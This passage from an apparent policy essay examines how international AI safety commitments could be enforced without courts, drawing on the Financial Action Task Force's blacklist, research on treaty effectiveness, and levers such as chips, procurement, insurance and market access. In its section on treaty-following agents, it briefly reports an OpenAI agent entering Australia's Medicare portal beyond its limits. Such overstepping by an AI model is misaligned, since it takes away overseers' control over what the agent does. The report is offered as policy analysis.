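This process can easily be reversed. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, which again left only the voluntary commitments at federal level. Voluntary commitments can also replace legislation if ministers who have just announced an agreement feel less need to pass laws. Governments may have their own reasons to be lenient with developers. Canada signed the Paris Call alongside Cohere, a Canadian developer, shortly after announcing a $1.6 billion investment in the company.

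One clause of the Call could widen safety commitments without another summit. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The clause has no effect where no such standards exist, but a government can recognise standards without anyone else's consent. If Canada or Norway declared the safety chapter of the EU's code to be its national standard, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would already have publicly promised to comply with it there.

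## Pressure without a judgment, and how well it works

If Canada recognised the EU's safety chapter as its own standard and OpenAI then ignored it, no international court would hear the case. Someone would have to impose consequences in another way, which usually has disadvantages for whoever does it.

### Who pays for the pressure

| Pressure | Who bears the cost of applying it | Who can most easily ignore it |
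|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | The critic, slightly | Governments that control their media; companies whose customers don't care |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Every party that loses the benefits of cooperation | A party that wants the agreement to end |
| Loss of aid or membership rights | The remaining members, and often poor people in the target country | Rich or already isolated states |
| Loss of market access | Traders and customers on both sides | Large or self-sufficient economies |
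| Action by a national regulator | Taxpayers, and customers if the company leaves | Companies with no business in the country |

When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States stopped telling Russia the status and location of American missiles and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. Each side then knew less about the other's weapons, and Russia didn't resume participation.

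Suspending a member's rights works only if the member values them. In February 2000 the Financial Action Task Force threatened to suspend Austria unless it abolished anonymous savings accounts, and Austria gave way within months. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine and lost one of its largest contributors, but the war continued. Belarus responded to its suspension under the Aarhus Convention by leaving.

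Governments can also restrict trade without going to court. Under CITES, a committee of member governments can recommend that all members stop trading in protected species with a country that hasn't passed the required laws or sent its reports. The suspension ends when the country complies.

Outside pressure can make up for slow monitoring. In the repeated game between two developers, when the reward for cheating is high (T = 9, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9), the agreement holds only if breaches are detected within two quarters. Suppose outsiders impose a lasting penalty worth 3 per quarter once they learn of a breach. After detection, the cheat earns −2 per quarter instead of 1, and the longest tolerable lag rises to five quarters. This result depends heavily on whether the outsiders can sustain the penalty.

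### From drug money to weapons of mass destruction

The Financial Action Task Force avoids this problem by leaving most of the punishment to banks. The G7 created the Task Force in 1989, initially for one year, to fight the laundering of drug money. It issued its 40 Recommendations in April 1990, and in 1996 its members extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes.

In October 2001, within two months of the 11 September attacks, the members added rules on terrorist financing. The political scientist Julia Morse points out that the hijackers' money had moved mainly through ordinary bank transfers, and that no one had flagged any of them as suspicious. According to U4's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2015), the 2012 edition of the Recommendations also covers the financing of weapons proliferation. In 2018 the members added cryptocurrencies.

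None of these additions needed ratification, because the members adopted a new text. Parliaments still had to pass the laws it called for. About 40 members write the rules. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies and have promised to follow rules they had little part in writing.

According to U4, the Task Force's peer review of a country, called a mutual evaluation, takes about a year. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve, the members can put it on a public list.

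The current listing system dates from February 2010. Most listed countries are on the "grey list", which is for governments that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. The worst cases go on a "black list". The Task Force has asked its members to take countermeasures, such as restricting financial dealings, only against Iran and North Korea.

The Task Force can't fine a country, but national regulators can fine a bank that fails to check risky customers. Morse puts such fines at nearly $2 billion in 2021. Many banks therefore treat the list as a warning and may delay payments to a listed country, charge more for them or close accounts. Banks in that country then press their government to change the law. The banks and their customers pay for most of this, so the governments that wrote the list can keep up the pressure for years.

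### Morse's evidence that the list changes laws

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied how quickly countries made terrorist financing a crime. About 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. Between February 2010 and June 2016, 57 countries were on the Task Force's list at some point, and 46 of them had come off it by the end of that period.

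In one version of the analysis, in Morse's appendix, 72 of 132 countries passed such a law during the period. Among countries that still lacked the law, a listed country was almost nine times as likely to pass it at any given time as an unlisted one. This estimate adjusts for earlier laws, alliances with the United States, whether a country's grades were bad enough for listing, and several other differences. Bad grades alone made no clear difference, so the public list seems to have had an effect beyond that of the evaluation. Countries with closer ties to foreign banks reacted more strongly.

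Morse also examined lending by foreign banks from 2010 to 2015. Lending to listed countries was about 14 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 25 per cent lower when the analysis took account of the trade balance. To check whether these countries were already losing loans, Morse reran the analysis as if the listings had happened several years earlier, and the fall disappeared.

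In the Philippines, foreign lending held steady at first, then dropped sharply when the Task Force threatened to move the country to a harsher list. Companies that handle the money that Filipinos abroad send home lobbied for the new law. Turkey changed its law only after the Task Force also threatened to suspend its membership.

The comparison is imperfect because most grey-listed governments had already promised in writing to improve their laws, so they were probably more willing to act than unlisted governments with similar problems. But the threat of being listed may have led them to make that promise. Listed countries also received an action plan and closer monitoring, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of the banks.

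### Whether banks really pull out

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that banks are the reason. In a later version of their paper, they repeated Morse's analysis of bank lending and found that it covered only ten of the 47 listed countries because of gaps in the data. When they removed the control variables to include all 47, the fall in lending shrank to less than 3 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. They also found no clear effect when they filled the gaps with estimates, and they did not find that listing reduced foreign investment or World Bank aid.

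Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that banks have better information than the list provides. A bank can buy a risk profile of an individual customer from a specialist company, and it may have to consult dozens of other lists that contradict one another. Governments fear the list because they believe it frightens investors, a belief that Case-Ruchala and Nance call a "rational myth".

Their method also has problems, since removing the controls may hide a real effect and estimated data are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Records of payment messages between banks show that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) also finds worse economic figures in listed countries, mainly between 2008 and 2015. From 2016 the Task Force listed only countries that had committed to a plan, and some indicators, such as the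 value of publicly traded companies, improved after those listings.

The evidence that listing speeds up legislation is thus much stronger than the evidence that it costs a country money. A threat can work because governments believe it, but it may stop working if a finance minister reads the research and decides to risk being listed.

Passing a law is also easier than applying it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 per cent of states fully or largely comply with the rule that money laundering must be a crime. Yet banks often fail to check customers properly, and in field experiments banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Morse reports that terrorist attacks decline after countries adopt strong laws, but warns that the laws may not be the cause. Nobody has good enough data to tell whether money laundering has declined.

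### Poor countries on the list, rich ones off it

Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have been on the list at some time. Of the countries listed in mid-2025, 12 were in Africa and only three (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands) were in what the consultancy calls the Global North.

Germany and Brazil, which the Task Force never listed, were slower than many listed countries to adopt full laws on terrorist financing. The United States has never been listed either, though in 2016 examiners gave it the lowest grade for stopping people from hiding who owns a company. Congress passed a law to correct this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

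The harm can reach people who have nothing to do with crime. Morse says that some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more, and that Vanuatu and Nauru were for a time almost cut off from foreign banking. Stricter capital rules for banks after the financial crisis contributed to this along with the list. But a small country with little financial crime can reasonably ask why it must bear the effects of rules designed around larger countries.

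The Task Force has answered part of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and places with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time. The listing of Monaco and Bulgaria shows that richer countries aren't immune. The largest economies may still be immune, because other countries fear how those economies' banks will react.

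### What Hoffman's team found about 224 studies

The Task Force is only one organisation. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) reviews research on treaties in general. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, Steven Hoffman says in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, he says in *Do international treaties work?* (Nautilus).

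Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but the team found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping or security. Some treaties may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, associates the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour.

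The team also compared treaties' procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Chayes and Chayes, by contrast, had called the effort to write deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time" (quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, 2006).

Enforcement in this research doesn't require a court. Poirier and Hoffman's examples are financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's bodies, which governments can impose themselves. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and the suspension of a member's rights would presumably count too. Public criticism is a borderline case. The 2016 research plan by Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included "naming and shaming" along with fines and legal penalties,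 but the later summary mentions only the sanctions and expulsion.

The review therefore supports penalties without judges, but not relying on reports and complaints alone. This conflicts with the modest gains that Creamer and Simmons found after repeated human rights reviews. The findings may differ because Creamer and Simmons measured how often states took part, while Hoffman and colleagues compared the mechanisms in treaties. The Task Force's Recommendations aren't a treaty, so the review doesn't test them.

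Studies that measured change from signature found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and there was no effect when change was measured from the date a treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the social pressure of negotiating and signing may matter more than the legal duty. If so, AI declarations might achieve much of what a treaty could. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change, in which case signing would not have caused the change.

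### States choose which treaties to join

Suppose 40 countries consider a treaty on testing AI models. Twenty already plan to require the tests, and they sign. The other 20 have no such plans and stay out. A researcher who later compared the two groups would find that every member required tests and no other country did, although the treaty had changed nothing.

Political scientists have disagreed about whether accepting a rule of the International Monetary Fund changed how countries behaved. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries which accepted a duty not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions restricted them less. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund encouraged countries to accept the duty only when they were ready to keep it. After adjusting for this, von Stein found that most of the apparent effect disappeared.

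Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year by pairing countries that had accepted the duty with similar ones that hadn't, and they still found an effect. Pairing accounts only for differences researchers can measure, such as income or trade. Von Stein's method is meant to account for hidden differences too, but its results depend on assumptions about how states decide. Simmons later wrote that the available methods involve trade-offs and are "highly imperfect".

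Hoffman's review has the same difficulty because it combines studies of this kind, and no one can assign treaties to countries at random. The finding on child labour deserves particular caution because almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, leaving few non-members for comparison.

States don't add penalties to treaties at random either. If they accept penalties only in treaties they expect to keep, penalties will look more effective than they are. If they add them where the temptation to cheat is strongest, as the enforcement school expects, penalties will look less effective than they are. We don't know which bias is larger.

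An average across studies of carbon emissions, child labour and war may not describe any particular treaty well. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied some treaties too little to show a benefit, but still conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That conclusion goes further than this evidence allows.

Some specialists share their pessimism. Writing after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater complained of many meetings and decisions with very little effect on the environment, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

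### Chips, markets and other levers for AI

No government yet uses any of the measures below to punish a breach of an international AI safety commitment, though several are in use for other purposes.

US limits on chip sales to China don't depend on whether China keeps a safety promise. A wider group of suppliers is forming. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The declaration's reported aims are security and fewer dependencies, with no condition about testing models. The group could add such a condition, but its members would then have to refuse sales to each other's companies, as well as China's, if those companies didn't meet it.

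Finke describes a more even-handed proposal from some researchers, which could affect both leading powers equally. The parties would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development there by withholding them. But this would also let a rival shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on, unless the keys worked only for the largest training runs. Finke thinks that without such a system, reputation would matter most if countries with and without advanced AI still gained from trading with each other, but he is unsure that they would.

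Withholding access to test results would put pressure on countries by denying them a benefit rather than imposing a penalty. The AI institutes that already test models together could share sensitive findings, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, only with countries that report their own incidents. Small countries would value this access most, since the United States and China have their own testers. However, a country left out might keep using a dangerous model because nobody had warned it.

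Governments already attach conditions to the AI they buy. A presidential order of July 2025 requires American agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of political neutrality. A government could also require proof of outside safety testing. The American government is a large enough customer to influence American developers, but a small country that set such a condition would probably just lose access to the best product. Several governments buying together would have more influence.

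Insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. Some researchers and insurers want the industry to cover only developers that pass safety audits. This would put pressure on a leading developer only if the law required insurance or courts regularly awarded damages, because a rich company could otherwise go uninsured. No insurer has enough money to cover a catastrophe, so premiums can't reflect the worst risks.

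Restricting market access is the strongest of these forms of pressure in use, and it works best on companies that want to stay in the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, made changes and restored it within a month. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

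Under its AI Act, the EU can fine a developer and can also require it to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Restricting or withdrawing a model would also hurt European customers. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable, so Europeans went without the model while Meta kept its other markets.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes preventing treaty breaches instead of punishing them. Governments would deploy AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would violate a treaty named in advance. If an official told such an agent to attack another country's power grid and the treaty forbade such attacks, the agent would refuse.

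The proposal is meant to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. Once the other parties were satisfied that a government's agents followed the treaty, they wouldn't need to see every instruction. The proposal builds on existing methods, since developers already train models to follow written principles. The company Scale AI has advertised a military model trained partly on the laws of war. No state has agreed to use treaty-following agents.

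A government could still secretly run a second, unrestricted agent, so the other parties would have to check which agents it used. The detection lag would then be the time it took them to find the hidden agent instead of the forbidden act. The OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal also suggests that developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits.

Someone must also decide what the treaty means. The paper considers letting agents apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation or creating special bodies, which might include arbitrators. Arbitrators would be the kind of judge that governments have kept out. The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, so it wouldn't require a company to test a model before release.

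### Reaching Washington, Beijing and the leading developers

| Lever | United States | China | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | Only if its allies joined together | Yes, but less as its own production grows | Yes, if they depend on foreign suppliers |
| Shared test results | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly, through customers |
| Public procurement | Little | Little | Yes, above all by the American government |
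| Insurance | No | No | Only with compulsory cover or likely damages |
| Market entry | Indirectly, through its companies | Indirectly, through its companies | Yes, in the EU |
| Treaty-following agents (proposal) | Only if it agreed | Only if it agreed | Not under the present proposal |

The United States is the hardest country to pressure. American companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines that only a Dutch company can build. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory restrict supplies to the United States, but both rely on American protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts.

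China has shown that it can pressure Washington by itself. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. Within three weeks the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures. Although the dispute concerned trade rather than safety, it suggests that each government can hurt the other enough to force a bargain, but that neither can easily keep up the pressure for the years a lasting penalty might require.

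Developers are easier to pressure because they want customers in many countries. The EU probably has more influence over them than anyone except their home governments. But the US government can retaliate on behalf of American developers, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A European official deciding whether to withdraw an American model from the market would have to consider what that might cost European exporters of cars and wine.
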